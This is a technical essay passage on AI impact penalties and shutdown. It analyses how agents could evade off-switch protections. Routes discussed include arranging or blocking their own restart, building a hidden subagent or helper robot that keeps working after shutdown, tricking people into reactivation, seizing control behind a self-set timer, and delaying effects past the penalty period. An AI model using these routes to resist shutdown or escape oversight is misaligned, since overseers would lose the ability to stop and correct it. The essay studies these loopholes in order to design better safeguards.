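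The agent may still leave the switch alone if its task can wait until it is switched on again, because disabling the switch then gains it only 0.95 · (1 − r), and the penalty is still twice that. But if being switched off for any length of time would make it fail at the task, the gain stays at 0.95 and exceeds the penalty when r is above one half. The distinction between steady and urgent tasks therefore applies to both versions of AUP, although they scale the penalty differently.

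Reactivation also undermines the inaction rollouts, which protect the switch only if an idle agent is still off when the rollouts end. If people restart the agent before then, it is on at the end whether or not it interfered with the switch.

Suppose that throughout a 100-year epoch, the technician switches the robot off at five every afternoon and on again at seven every morning. At noon the robot considers disabling the switch. The immediate penalty is close to zero, because a robot that does nothing at noon can still disable the switch at one o'clock. The long-term penalty is also close to zero. If the epoch ends in the daytime, the robot is on at the end of both rollouts, and if it ends at night, the robot that did nothing will be switched on again within hours. The penalty would be only slightly larger if the robot waited until just before five. A night of 14 hours is about 0.00002 of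 a century, so for a goal whose reward is proportional to the time the robot is on, the raw penalty is at most about that size and would deter the robot only if the impact unit were tiny.

In the small reactivation model, the effect of a shutdown fades quickly. With ρ at 0.1, being on is worth about 9.7 more than being off when the off spell begins. Fifty steps later, the expected difference between the two rollouts is only 0.05, because the robot has almost certainly been switched on again. A rollout therefore has to run past the shutdown and stop before the restart, and no single length does this for every shutdown. Averaging over the whole rollout, as Krakovna and colleagues do, avoids the need to choose a length, because the penalty then includes the off spell even if the agent is back on by the end. Suppose being on counts as 1 and being off as 0, and an idle agent would go off after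 n steps and return k steps later. The penalty for disabling the switch is then γⁿ(1 − γᵏ). With γ at 0.99, that is 0.09 for a ten-step off spell starting in two steps, compared with 0.98 for a permanent shutdown.

Lemma 3 has a similar weakness, because it assumes that every long-term penalty is zero for an agent that is certain to be shut down by the end of the epoch. If the agent can be switched on again, it may be running at the end of the epoch despite an earlier shutdown. Even if it is off at that point, its attainable utility may not be zero, because it could return later. The lemma holds only if "shutdown" means that the agent is off at the end of the epoch and will not return within the horizon that follows.

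The lemma no longer holds, which is partly good because a robot that is switched off every night can now do some work instead of freezing. But freezing was also a safeguard when the long-term penalty had become too weak to deter the robot. In the warehouse, making a paperclip still uses a little energy and so has a measurable impact. The rule therefore doesn't freeze the robot, even though the long-term penalty for disabling the switch has almost vanished.

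A slight chance of being switched on again causes a different problem. If the robot expects to be off immediately and gives itself a 0.1 per cent chance of ever being switched on again, the impact unit can be at most about 0.001. If the robot is switched on again, it will keep using this tiny unit, as it would after a false alarm, and be far more cautious than before, unless the restart also erases the record of the unit.

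A restart may also erase the record of past penalties. The 2018 agent resets its penalty total at the start of each epoch, so if the software begins a new epoch whenever it starts up, every restart clears the total. A robot restarted each morning would then receive about 36,500 impact budgets in a century instead of one.

Suppose the robot has accumulated scaled penalties of 0.8 and is considering a job worth 0.5 with a penalty of 0.4. Before a restart, the job scores 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.7, so the robot does nothing. After a restart clears the accumulated total, the job scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the robot does it. Under Turner's formula, the robot has no reason to cause the restart itself, because the earlier 0.8 is still subtracted from the score of any plan that includes an action. If the designers wrote a planner that took the coming reset into account, the robot could gain by having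 itself switched off and on again, and being off briefly would add only a small penalty. Storing the total and the end date of the epoch outside the memory that a restart clears would prevent this.

Quick restarts also weaken the approval incentive, because the agent has less to lose if people switch it off. In the reactivation model, an act that raises the chance of an immediate shutdown by ten percentage points has an unscaled penalty of about 25 if the shutdown would be permanent, but just under 1 if people usually restart the agent within ten steps or so. Operators who always switch a misbehaving agent straight back on therefore reduce its penalty for misbehaving by a factor of about 26.

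### Arranging or blocking a restart

Before it is switched off, an agent may be able to influence whether and when it is switched on again. It could set a timer that restores the power, or damage its own power supply to prevent a restart. A penalty on any change in attainable utility applies to both actions, since the timer raises the utility the agent can attain and the damage lowers it. A penalty on losses alone would apply only to the damage.

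The scaled penalty is much larger for making a restart possible than for preventing one. If the shutdown would otherwise be permanent, and the robot sets a timer that gives it a 10 per cent chance of restarting at each step, its attainable utility rises from 1 to about 240. The scaled penalty is 239, and with λ at 0.67 the robot loses 160. If people would otherwise have restarted it at that rate, and the robot prevents them, its attainable utility falls from 240 to 1. The scaled penalty is just under 1, and the robot loses only 0.67. Dividing by what the agent could attain by doing nothing caps the penalty for any loss at λ, because the agent can't lose more than it had, but it doesn't cap the penalty for a gain.

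The penalty for bringing a restart forward is also small. Suppose the robot would be off for 100 steps on average and can reduce this to ten. Its attainable utility rises from 179 to 240, so the scaled penalty is about 0.35 and the robot loses 0.23. If a job worth 1 stays available for fifty steps, the earlier restart raises the robot's chance of being back in time from about 40 per cent to 99 per cent. That is worth roughly 0.6, so the robot brings the restart forward.

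An agent may be able to bring about its own restart without touching any hardware, since people decide when to restart it. Conitzer describes a setup in which an AI works in a sealed environment and people look at its work only after shutting it down. The seal is meant to prevent the AI from influencing anyone while it runs, but the AI might design its work to trick people into reactivating it outside that environment. Conitzer wonders why an AI would do this if its work becomes relevant only after it is off, and suggests that it might think people are looking early. An agent that values its time after a restart has a more direct reason to try to trick them.

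An impact penalty would discourage such a trick if people would otherwise have left the AI off and the comparison extends far enough to include the restart. It would also discourage honest behaviour that has the same effect. If a robot writes an accurate fault report that lets the technician repair it by morning instead of next week, it has brought its restart forward just as it would have by hiding the fault. In both cases the penalty depends on the change in the robot's prospects, not on whether the technician's decision was well informed.

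### Agents that want to be off

Reactivation is a different problem for an agent whose goal is to be off. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* discusses what goal would make a capable agent switch itself off harmlessly and do nothing else. One danger is that the agent would first build a subagent to turn all the matter in the universe into safeguards against the agent's accidental reactivation. Even a remote chance of a restart could be reason enough for an agent that cares only about staying off.

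*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes one way to create an agent that heads for shutdown, which is to make its reward negative everywhere except in the off state, where it is zero. In the reactivation model, suppose the robot loses 1 for each step it is on. A shutdown followed by a 1 per cent chance of restart at each step is worth about −178 to it, and a permanent shutdown is worth 0. It would therefore accept a penalty of up to about 178 to prevent anyone from switching it on again. The scaled AUP penalty for blocking the restart could never be more than λ, so it would make almost no difference. The 2018 version would do better, because the task can't be worth more than 1 and a conservative impact unit would push the penalty well above that.

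Goldstein and Robinson are less worried in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*. They propose giving an AI the sole final goal of being shut down and offering it access to the off switch in exchange for useful work. An AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips might keep checking and taking precautions forever after it had made them, but an AI that has shut down can't do anything further, so it would have to take any precautions before trying to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect the AI simply to press the button, because trying to overpower people first might provoke them into preventing the shutdown.

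This argument is strongest when people leave the AI off. If they routinely restart it, pressing the button no longer shuts it down permanently, and the AI has more reason to take precautions first. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI that seeks only a temporary shutdown might set up cyber defences beforehand so that people couldn't permanently disable it while it was off, especially if it had a secondary goal such as making paperclips. They add that training might accidentally produce an AI that wants to shut down as many times as possible, which would be particularly likely to protect itself.

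A commenter on the proposal argued that an AI that cared about each new shutdown would try to control both switches and turn itself off and on forever. One that wanted never to run again might destroy itself completely. One that cared about being off just once might switch itself back on afterwards and then do anything at all. To avoid all of these outcomes, the AI would have to want to be off now and be indifferent to whether anyone switched it on later.

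The safety of these designs also depends on how operators respond to a shutdown. As a failsafe, Conitzer's version of the proposal makes shutdown easy for an AI that has developed a dangerous capability. He points out that this is pointless if people immediately switch the AI back on and make the button harder to reach. He thinks a restart might make sense once people have studied what happened and learned enough to feel comfortable proceeding, but he worries that competing developers would not wait.

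*Stop button* falls under the last of the commenter's cases, in which one shutdown is enough. Its shutdown score requires that the button is pressed and the AI shuts down within a reasonable period, such as a minute. In the discussion, the proposal's author admitted that the AI could arrange to restart afterwards. Having satisfied the shutdown part of its score, it could then pursue its task without having to remain correctable. He blamed this flaw on the lack of a proper impact measure, not on the use of counterfactuals.

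The reactivation model supports him when people meant the shutdown to be permanent, because the robot then incurs a penalty of 160 for arranging a restart to do a job worth 1. If people would have restarted the robot the next morning anyway, the restart is part of the baseline and incurs no penalty. The robot then comes back with its shutdown score already secured, so that score gives it no reason to obey a second press of the button.

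## Effects that continue while the agent is off

Accepting shutdown and being harmless once shut down are separate properties. A robot might let a technician switch it off but leave a tap running that later floods the warehouse. It might also have built a second machine that keeps working after the robot is off.

### Safe to switch off at any moment

Turner calls an impact measure "shutdown-safe" when it penalises plans that would have a large impact if someone disabled the agent partway through. His example of an unsafe plan is juggling bombs, which is harmless only while the juggler keeps juggling.

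He argued that AUP meets this condition because standby resembles shutdown, so an inaction rollout also covers the effects of switching the agent off. If the bombs fall during the rollout, the agent is penalised for throwing them. The argument does not hold where being idle differs from losing power, as when the technician cuts the power and the warehouse robot drops the crate.

Turner's evidence comes from a gridworld called Beware of Dog, in which the agent must reach its goal without running over a dog. Crossing the dog's path is harmless if the agent keeps moving, but if it stops there, the dog runs into it. The AUP planner waited and crossed only near the end of its plan, when stopping on the path would no longer incur a penalty. Someone had predicted during development that AUP agents would avoid plans in which stopping partway would have a large impact, even if completing the plan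 would not.

The late crossing also shows that a rollout can miss a collision, because it lasts only as long as the plan. If the dog needs four steps to reach the agent and the plan has three left, the rollout ends before the collision. Switching the agent off at that moment would still leave it standing in the dog's way.

### Plans that are safe only when finished

Shutdown safety puts a high penalty on some useful work. Suppose the warehouse robot has to unbolt a tall rack from the wall and bolt it back two metres further along. If it stopped between these steps, the rack would topple onto the sorting line and cut the robot's average attainable utility from 1 to 0.7. Unbolting the rack therefore incurs a penalty of 0.3. Once the rack is loose, it will topple by default, so bolting it back incurs another 0.3. With N at 1 and an impact unit of 0.5, the scaled total is 1.2, which is more than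 any task can be worth. The robot never moves the rack, even though the finished job would have changed almost nothing.

*Test cases for impact regularisation methods* credits a more alarming case to Adam Gleave. A system has built most of a nuclear power plant, which will soon start up and emit dangerous radiation unless the system adds the safety features. With a stepwise inaction baseline, the radiation is the default, so preventing it counts as impact. A system that foresaw the radiation would have incurred the penalty earlier, for the step that made the plant able to run, and might have installed the safety features first. The problem remains if the system learns of the danger too late, or if no order of work is safe throughout.

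Lindner and colleagues object to inaction rollouts for a similar reason: an agent can jump, but it can't plan its landing in the rollout. They suggest using a different policy for the rollouts, such as the one the agent is following. The robot's rollout would then end with the rack bolted to the wall, and the penalty would almost disappear. But this assumes that nobody interrupts the robot, so it removes the protection that made the plan shutdown-safe. A designer could weight the two kinds of rollout by the chance of an interruption, but the protection would then depend on the agent's forecast of that chance. If the chance were 2 per cent, unbolting the rack would incur a penalty of about 0.006.

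Turner lists plans with a dangerous middle among his open questions, and says agents seem to need some workaround to carry them out. One workaround is to build a machine that finishes the job alone. In Turner's example, an agent that has to drive someone around could build a self-driving car and start it with a single action. If the agent then stands idle, the car still completes the journey, so the rollout contains no half-finished plan. A penalty meant to make an agent safe to switch off can therefore favour plans that continue without it. A reader replied that such a successor would be harder to interrupt than the original agent.

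### Stopping the agent without stopping its work

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, distinguishes a shutdown button from an abort button. He imagines an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines to paint a car pink. If someone presses the shutdown button, the AI switches off or suspends itself to disk, but the nanomachines may keep going. An AI with an abort button would have designed the nanomachines so that an abort instruction at any time would make them all quietly self-destruct, with very little further action from the AI. The partly completed plan and the abort procedure together would then have little impact.

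Turner raises the same gap as an open question. He thinks AUP is shutdown-safe but notes that an agent's existing operations don't necessarily stop when the agent is shut down, and he asks whether we should expect an impact measure to ensure they stop.

AUP's rollout after the nanomachines are released includes whatever they do while the agent stands idle, so releasing them incurs a large penalty if the agent expects them to change its abilities greatly. But the penalty doesn't require that anyone be able to stop them, and an abort procedure is most useful when the agent's forecast is wrong. If the agent wrongly predicts that they will stop after painting one car, it can release them with little penalty, and people then have no way to stop them.

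The penalty can even discourage the agent from aborting. Once the nanomachines are at work, a pink car is the default outcome, so recalling them departs from the default. To avoid this, the designers could have the button trigger the self-destruction without any action by the agent.

Switching the agent off temporarily doesn't help if its work continues in the meantime. If the nanomachines doubled in number every hour and the technician switched the agent off from five in the afternoon until seven the next morning, each one would have become 16,384 by then.

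### Armstrong's two buttons

Stuart Armstrong developed the best-known objection to AUP in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. His agent lives in a gridworld with a blue button and a red button. Its task is to have a robot step on the blue button, and the penalty's only auxiliary goal is to have a robot step on the red one. Each goal gives a reward only once, no matter which robot steps on the button. The agent can assemble three nearby pieces into a subagent with the same abilities as itself.

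If pressing the red button is worth 1 and the agent is n steps away from it, the agent's attainable utility for the auxiliary goal is γⁿ. The agent starts eight steps away, so with γ = 0.9 its attainable utility is 0.43. At one step away, it would be 0.9.

With the stepwise inaction baseline and no rollouts, the agent escapes the penalty as follows:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs. It could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its attainable utility doesn't change.
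2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then to do whatever the agent would like.
3. It attaches the legs and activates the subagent. The subagent can't help or hinder it during those two turns, so the attainable utility still doesn't change.
4. It does nothing from then on. The penalty compares its action with a no-op, and its action is a no-op, so the penalty is zero at every later step.

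The subagent is now free to do anything.

Inaction rollouts place some limits on the subagent. After activating it, the agent does nothing, as the rollout assumes, so the subagent can't behave well in the rollout and badly in reality. Armstrong argues that the stepwise baseline then works like the inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists.

To show what this leaves open, he considers a penalty on gains alone. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, and a long corridor avoids it. The agent would have to take the long corridor, because the short one would bring it within eight steps of the red button and incur a penalty. The subagent can take the short corridor because the penalty depends on how quickly the agent could get the red button pressed, and the agent is still eight steps away.

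This works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south!", the agent could get the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would return. The subagent must also avoid stepping on the red button, since the agent could otherwise satisfy the auxiliary goal by waiting. The penalty now restricts only what the agent does, which is weaker than restricting what it is able to do.

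An agent can use a subagent to get around a penalty on gaining ability, but not a penalty on losing it. Suppose the agent gives its only pair of legs to an independent subagent. It can no longer reach the red button, so its attainable utility falls to zero and it incurs a penalty. It avoids the penalty only if the subagent still obeys its orders. Naiff and Goel summarise the pattern by calling AUP and relative reachability "indexical", meaning that they measure what the agent itself can do.

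| Penalty | Effect of building a subagent |
|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Later penalties are zero and the subagent has no restrictions |
| Inaction baseline or inaction rollouts, gains only | The subagent can come close to things the agent must avoid, but can't do them |
| Inaction baseline or inaction rollouts, losses only | No escape |
| Inaction baseline or inaction rollouts, any change | Escape is possible if the subagent keeps the agent's abilities from rising or falling |
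| Facts about the world instead of the agent's abilities | No escape |

The 2018 version of AUP penalises any change and uses inaction rollouts. In Armstrong's gridworld, an agent could satisfy such a penalty by giving its legs to a subagent that obeys an order to press the red button but always takes eight turns to reach it. A real agent would have to do this for many auxiliary goals at once. Armstrong has no general proof that it could, but he points out that it would also have many more actions to choose from and would only need to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it.

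The agent doesn't need a subagent to avoid the penalty. If it could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could take the short corridor past the red button without becoming any more able to press it. The penalty has this weakness because it depends on what the agent could do later, which the agent can itself restrict.

### When the agent is off and the subagent is not

A permanent shutdown makes the construction easier. Suppose the warehouse robot expects the technician to shut it down for good at five. At four it builds a second robot without an off-switch, and programs it to stand still until the first robot is off and then to sort parcels by any means available. The second robot does nothing while the first is on, so the first robot's abilities hardly change. After five, the first robot's attainable utility is zero whatever the second robot does. Apart from the loss of the parts,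 the first robot therefore incurs almost no immediate or long-term penalty.

In Armstrong's gridworld, the subagent has to keep the agent's attainable utility constant. In this example, the technician keeps the robot's attainable utility constant by reducing it to zero. The zero-unit rule would stop the robot from acting only if the robot were completely certain that it would be shut down.

The second robot also undermines the comparison between standby and shutdown. It does nothing while the first robot is on standby and starts work when the first robot is switched off, so a rollout with the first robot on standby includes none of the effects of shutting it down.

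In Turner's formalism, nothing that happens after a permanent shutdown adds to the first robot's score, so it has no reason to arrange work for the night. But it might build a helper to speed up the afternoon's sorting, and it would have no reason to make the helper stop at five. Carey and Everitt (2025), in *Shutdown Problem*, avoid this gap by defining a system as shut down only when any subagents have shut down too.

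A scheduled restart gives the robot a motive to leave a helper working overnight. If the robot gets credit for parcels it finds sorted in the morning, a helper that matches its rate of 100 parcels an hour would add 1,400 during the 14 hours the robot is off. The restart also restores part of the penalty, because a helper that blocked the conveyor belt overnight would reduce what the robot could attain the next day. The robot would also lose out if the technician found the helper and decided not to switch the robot on again. A helper that stays hidden and doesn't change what the robot can attain avoids both that part of the penalty and the risk of the robot being left off.

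### Replies and repairs

Turner argued in 2018 that creating a high-impact successor would be about as impactful as being that successor, because AUP doesn't depend on who is to blame. Armstrong's gridworld is a counterexample, because the measured impact there depends on how much control the agent keeps.

The obvious fix is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty. Armstrong objects that designers would first have to define a subagent. The subagent in his example could be so simple that it only moves in a straight line, which makes it little different from a boulder that the agent has set rolling. A boulder can't choose its direction, so it makes no sense to ask what it could achieve if it tried.

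One commenter traced the loophole to the comparison with the agent's own no-op and considered dropping that comparison. Without it, the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a person from a subagent.

A reviewer suggested that the impact penalty might be high enough to rule out building a powerful, general subagent. If the agent's attainable utility depends mostly on which subagents it could build, and specialised ones are easier to build, then spending its resources on a general one might reduce its attainable utility for every auxiliary goal. This argument assumes that the agent can't build many subagents quickly. Armstrong replied that a clever agent needs to find only one design that avoids the penalty.

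In 2020, Turner proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. To keep the penalty low, a subagent would then have to stop the agent from getting better at its task, which seems to remove the reason for building the subagent. He also limited the penalty to gains and divided it by how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for a step. In the Correction gridworld, the revised agent disabled its off-switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, while the original model-free version did so for any λ up to 1. A critic complained that the revision could no longer prevent side effects in general, and that Turner seemed to have tested it only on that gridworld.

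Armstrong found a way around the revision, using an idea that Turner credits to a reader called Ofer. Suppose a subagent takes ten turns to build. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if the subagent is finished on turn ten, but to start the task at once if it is finished on turn eleven. Then neither pausing for a turn during construction nor continuing changes the agent's attainable utility. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and the penalty stays at zero.

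Turner broadly accepted that an agent can undermine AUP by restricting its own future actions. The problem had survived his other changes, which he took as some evidence that it was harder than earlier ones, but he still expected a better design to solve it. The revision adds nothing for an agent that is off, because the agent's attainable utility for its task is also zero.

Another approach is to make the agent value control over its subagents. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) predicts that, in an uncertain environment with limited resources, an agent penalised for losing flexibility would build only subagents that it can easily stop or give new goals. This fits Armstrong's finding about losses, but a penalty on losses alone does not stop an agent from escaping shutdown. The agent also can't stop its subagents once it is off. In *Corrigibility with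 Utility Preservation* (2019), the main agent sends its subagent a stop signal after someone presses the button, which works only if the main agent is still running at that point.

A measure based on facts about the world, like the one in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, avoids the objection because it counts changes regardless of which machine causes them. It would count the second robot's night of sorting in full if its list of facts included the state of the warehouse. But designers have to choose that list, which is a different weakness.

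### Effects postponed until after the accounting period

AUP adds up penalties over an epoch, and an agent might avoid some of them by delaying an effect until the epoch is over. It could also wait until late in the epoch to start slow-acting plans. If an effect takes ten years to develop, the rollout for an action in year 20 of a 100-year epoch covers all of it, but the rollout for an action in year 95 covers only its first five years.

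The definition of attainable utility gives some protection. Attainable utility at the end of the epoch includes what the agent could achieve over at least another 100 years, so an effect due in year 101 can still count. But the calculation assumes that the agent will act as well as possible for each goal from then on, and an agent free to act could often prevent the effect. The effect would then barely reduce its attainable utility.

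Turner listed the problem among the method's flaws. One answer he considered was for people to commit to shutting down any agent that starts acting again after a long idle period. That would deter an agent from sitting idle for 95 years, but it would not deter one that did small jobs throughout and saved a slow-acting plan for the end.

The long-term penalty does not count effects that occur after a permanent shutdown. If the robot expects to be shut down permanently at five o'clock, a tap that floods the warehouse at six does not change this penalty, because the robot's attainable utility at six is zero with or without the flood. The immediate penalty may also be small, because a robot that stayed on could turn off the tap.

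A scheduled restart helps, because the robot returns at seven to a flooded warehouse where it can achieve less, and a rollout that runs past seven includes the damage. This benefit disappears if the software begins a new epoch at each startup, because the period over which it counts impact then ends every evening.

### A shutdown timer that the agent sets itself

The reader who had asked Turner about seizing control or going into a box also described a way to remove the difference between the two rollouts. If people will shut the agent down in 100 steps, it can seize control now and set itself to shut down automatically and irreversibly at that same step. It is then off at the end of both rollouts, so the long-term penalty is zero.

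Turner called this case trickier and gave three answers. First, an agent that is certain to be shut down would have an impact unit of zero and do nothing. Second, the immediate penalty would be large, because control helps with most auxiliary goals and an agent pursuing one of them would cancel the timer. Third, a further test, which he called intent verification, would rule out the timer.

The zero-unit rule again requires complete certainty. The immediate penalty is more complicated than Turner's answer suggests, because it compares seizing control now with doing nothing for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible. Suppose the auxiliary goal's score is the fraction of the next 1,000 steps that the agent is on. If the agent does nothing now, it can seize control at the next step without setting a timer and score 1. If it seizes control now with a timer that nobody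 can cancel, it is on for only 100 steps and scores 0.1, so the penalty is 0.9. If the timer can be cancelled, the agent would do best on the goal by cancelling it, which gives a score of 1 and no penalty.

The reader's irreversible timer therefore fails, but a reversible one might succeed for the same reason Turner thought it would fail. His argument about the box still offers some protection, since even one extra step of control may be worth more than a paperclip. The agent also couldn't use a reversible timer to stay on permanently, because cancelling the timer would depart from a default of shutdown and incur the full long-term penalty. But the agent would still have 100 steps in control, which may be enough for an urgent task.

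If people would restart the agent before the rollouts end, it no longer needs a timer to hide that it disabled its switch, because it is on at the end either way. Seizing control becomes harder to hide, because a restarted agent normally has no control over people. An agent that has seized control and is still on can attain more than the restarted agent, and one that has shut itself down for good can attain less. To match the default, the agent would have to give up control and return with its ordinary abilities.

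### Testing intent verification

To prevent tricks of this kind, Turner proposed checking whether each action helps with the task. For every action except the no-op, the agent calculates the best task score it could reach by the end of the epoch after taking it. If that is no higher than the best score it could reach after doing nothing for a step, the action gets a penalty of 1.01, which rules it out. Turner reasoned that an agent has no innocent reason to take an action that doesn't advance its task.

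The test works well against a shutdown timer that the agent sets as a separate action, since turning itself off doesn't help it finish anything. It also catches a device whose only purpose is to delay a side effect. But it may miss a timer that the agent combines with something useful in a single action. Turner's stricter version allows only the best actions for the task, or perhaps nearly the best. A timer that goes off after the task is complete doesn't lower the task score, so this version may not exclude it either.

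Subagents are a bigger gap, because building one is often the quickest way to do the job. The self-driving car passes the basic test, and Turner regarded that as acceptable. In Armstrong's gridworld, each step of building the subagent also brings the blue button press closer. The stricter test might exclude the two-turn pause in the subagent's program, since the pause delays the press, but a test that allows nearly optimal actions would probably allow the pause too.

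Intent verification also rules out precautions that don't advance the task. If the task is to generate electricity, adding the safety features to Gleave's power plant may not raise the score. Fitting Yudkowsky's nanomachines with a self-destruct mechanism wouldn't help to paint the car either. Designers would have to write such precautions into the task, but they use an impact penalty because they can't list everything that matters.

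If a restart is scheduled, the test would allow the robot to build its night-time helper, because the parcels sorted overnight raise the score the robot can reach by the end of the epoch. Programming the helper to stop when the technician switches off the robot would lower that score, so a separate step that did only this would get the penalty of 1.01.

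## Existing models of interruption and shutdown

Impact penalties address the off-switch indirectly, by penalising changes in what an agent can attain. Other models address interruption or shutdown directly. In some, the agent always resumes operating, and in others it never does, usually because of how the model represents being off.

### Interruption as a change of policy

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how interruptions can distort what an agent learns. In its example, a robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody meant to change its task. Orseau and Armstrong propose keeping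 the agent running and temporarily replacing its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. The interruption then looks to the agent like its own choice rather than part of the environment.

An interruption scheme has three parts. I(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether to interrupt the agent after history h, for instance because someone has pressed a button. The replacement policy π_INT might make the robot stand still. θ is the probability that an interruption takes effect once I calls for one. If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action a is

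θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

θ has to start below 1, because an agent that people always stopped in the same place would never learn what else it could do there. It must then rise towards 1. One permitted schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t counts time steps and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c at 1, about 14 per cent of interruptions fail after a thousand steps and 7 per cent still fail after a million. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. The agent also draws afresh at every step, so even when θ is 0.99, a 100-step interruption has only a 37 per cent chance of running without a gap.

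The definition of safe interruptibility compares what the agent's own policy would earn if all interruptions stopped now with what the best possible policy would earn from the same point, also without interruptions. An agent is safely interruptible if the gap between these two values shrinks to zero over time, for any I and any π_INT, under some schedule that takes θ to 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero. Under both versions, the agent must learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

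An agent that correctly accounts for interruptions fails this test. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and one action gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and never leads to an interruption, for a discounted total of 1.8. Another course of action gives 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but passes through a state where an interruption can reduce the agent's reward to zero. If interruptions there take effect with probability at least 0.5, that course is worth at most 1.75. An agent that maximises the reward it actually expects to receive therefore avoids the state where people can interrupt it.

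### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard methods of learning action values by trial and error. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, both adjust their estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent really takes next

Suppose a robot's best action beside a shelf is worth 10, standing still there is worth 4, and operators make it stand still on half its visits. Q-learning uses 10 as the value of arriving at the shelf, because its target assumes the best action. Sarsa's target uses the action actually taken, which is worth 7 on average, so the robot may learn to avoid the shelf. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with Safe Sarsa, which draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy even when an interruption has forced a different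 one. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not.

The proofs assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent can reach each one from every other. This excludes permanent shutdown, because the agent could never leave the off-state. The guarantee therefore covers only temporary interruptions, unlike the 2018 version of AUP, which covers only permanent shutdown. Another theorem extends the weaker guarantee to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment.

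The model also doesn't cover a robot that is powered off overnight, even though the shutdown is temporary. In the model, an interrupted agent keeps observing and learning while the replacement policy controls it. If a technician cuts the warehouse robot's power at five and restores it at seven the next morning, the robot observes nothing in between. In its data, being near the technician at five leads straight to the following morning, and Q-learning treats this transition as part of the environment. Shutdown was also part of the environment in the Correction gridworld, where the agent that learned by trial and error disabled its switch.

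Arbital's *Utility indifference* attributes the positive results to the Q-learner's inability to expect interruptions. However often it has been interrupted, a Q-learner assumes that it will always take the best action. An agent that understood what the button does could work out the consequences before anyone had pressed it. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems concern what agents learn from interruptions, not how they would plan around a switch they knew about, and *Utility indifference* expresses doubt that a more general AI would have the Q-learner's limitation.

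Ignoring interruptions is also a disadvantage when they are routine. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of an agent that people interrupt for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, or with advance notice. They would want the agent to prepare so that the pause does as little harm as possible to its current tasks, and they think this may need "a completely different solution". A Q-learner holding a crate at 1:59 a.m. has no reason to put it down, because it expects to be in control a minute later.

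If an agent uses Q-learning to estimate the attainable utilities in its impact penalty, the estimates for the auxiliary goals ignore policy interruptions. Disabling the off switch then changes none of these estimates and carries almost no penalty. This is harmless as long as the agent also learns its task with Q-learning, because it then expects no benefit from disabling the switch. But if the agent plans its task with a model that includes interruptions, it has a reason to disable the switch and incurs almost no penalty for doing so.

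### Death as missing probability

AIXI is an idealised agent that no computer could run. It plans using a mixture of all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Some programs in the mixture eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. If only two observations are possible, for example, it might assign them 0.5 and 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned.

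Suppose the probabilities an agent assigns to its possible next percepts sum to only 0.8. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing 0.2 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to giving that 0.2 to a death state in which the agent receives a reward of 0 forever.

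Whether such an agent avoids death depends on where zero lies on its reward scale. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, if the agent receives a reward of 0.5 at every step, living has a value of 5 and dying has a value of 0, so it prefers to live. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, the value of living falls to −5 while the value of dying stays at 0, so it prefers to die. For an agent that can't die, the same subtraction would lower the value of every plan by 10 without changing its choices.

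AUP's empty tape also scores 0, but Turner requires every other score to lie between 0 and 1, so being off can never score higher than being on. The penalty for disabling the switch depends on this convention. Suppose the designers of the agent in the three-square world subtracted 1 from every other auxiliary score but left the empty tape at 0. The agent can attain every goal in full while it is on, so its attainable utility would then be 0, the same as when it is off. Disabling the switch would carry no penalty, however likely the human was to press it. The designers might not notice that they had removed the protection, because the subtraction would not affect the penalties for actions that only change what a running agent can do.

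AIXI also becomes overconfident about its survival. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that its estimate of the probability of death, along its actual history, tends to 0 whatever the true probability, because an agent only ever observes that it has survived. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to a world where it can't die and one where it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step. Its initial estimate of the chance of dying at the next step is 5 per cent. After it survives 50 steps, its estimate is 0.05 per cent, even if it is in the dangerous world. The estimate may stay high for actions it doesn't take.

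If an AUP agent formed its forecasts this way, the penalty for disabling the switch in the three-square world would fall from 0.1 to 0.001. A smaller gain in reward would then be enough for the agent to move the cabinet in front of the switch.

In this model, an agent that people switch off and later restart does not die. AIXI's history is a sequence of observations with no gaps, so no probability is missing as long as another observation eventually follows. At most, the agent sees that the clock has jumped forward. A robot that has been switched off and restarted on a thousand nights therefore has a record of unbroken survival, and it is most confident of surviving just before it is scrapped.

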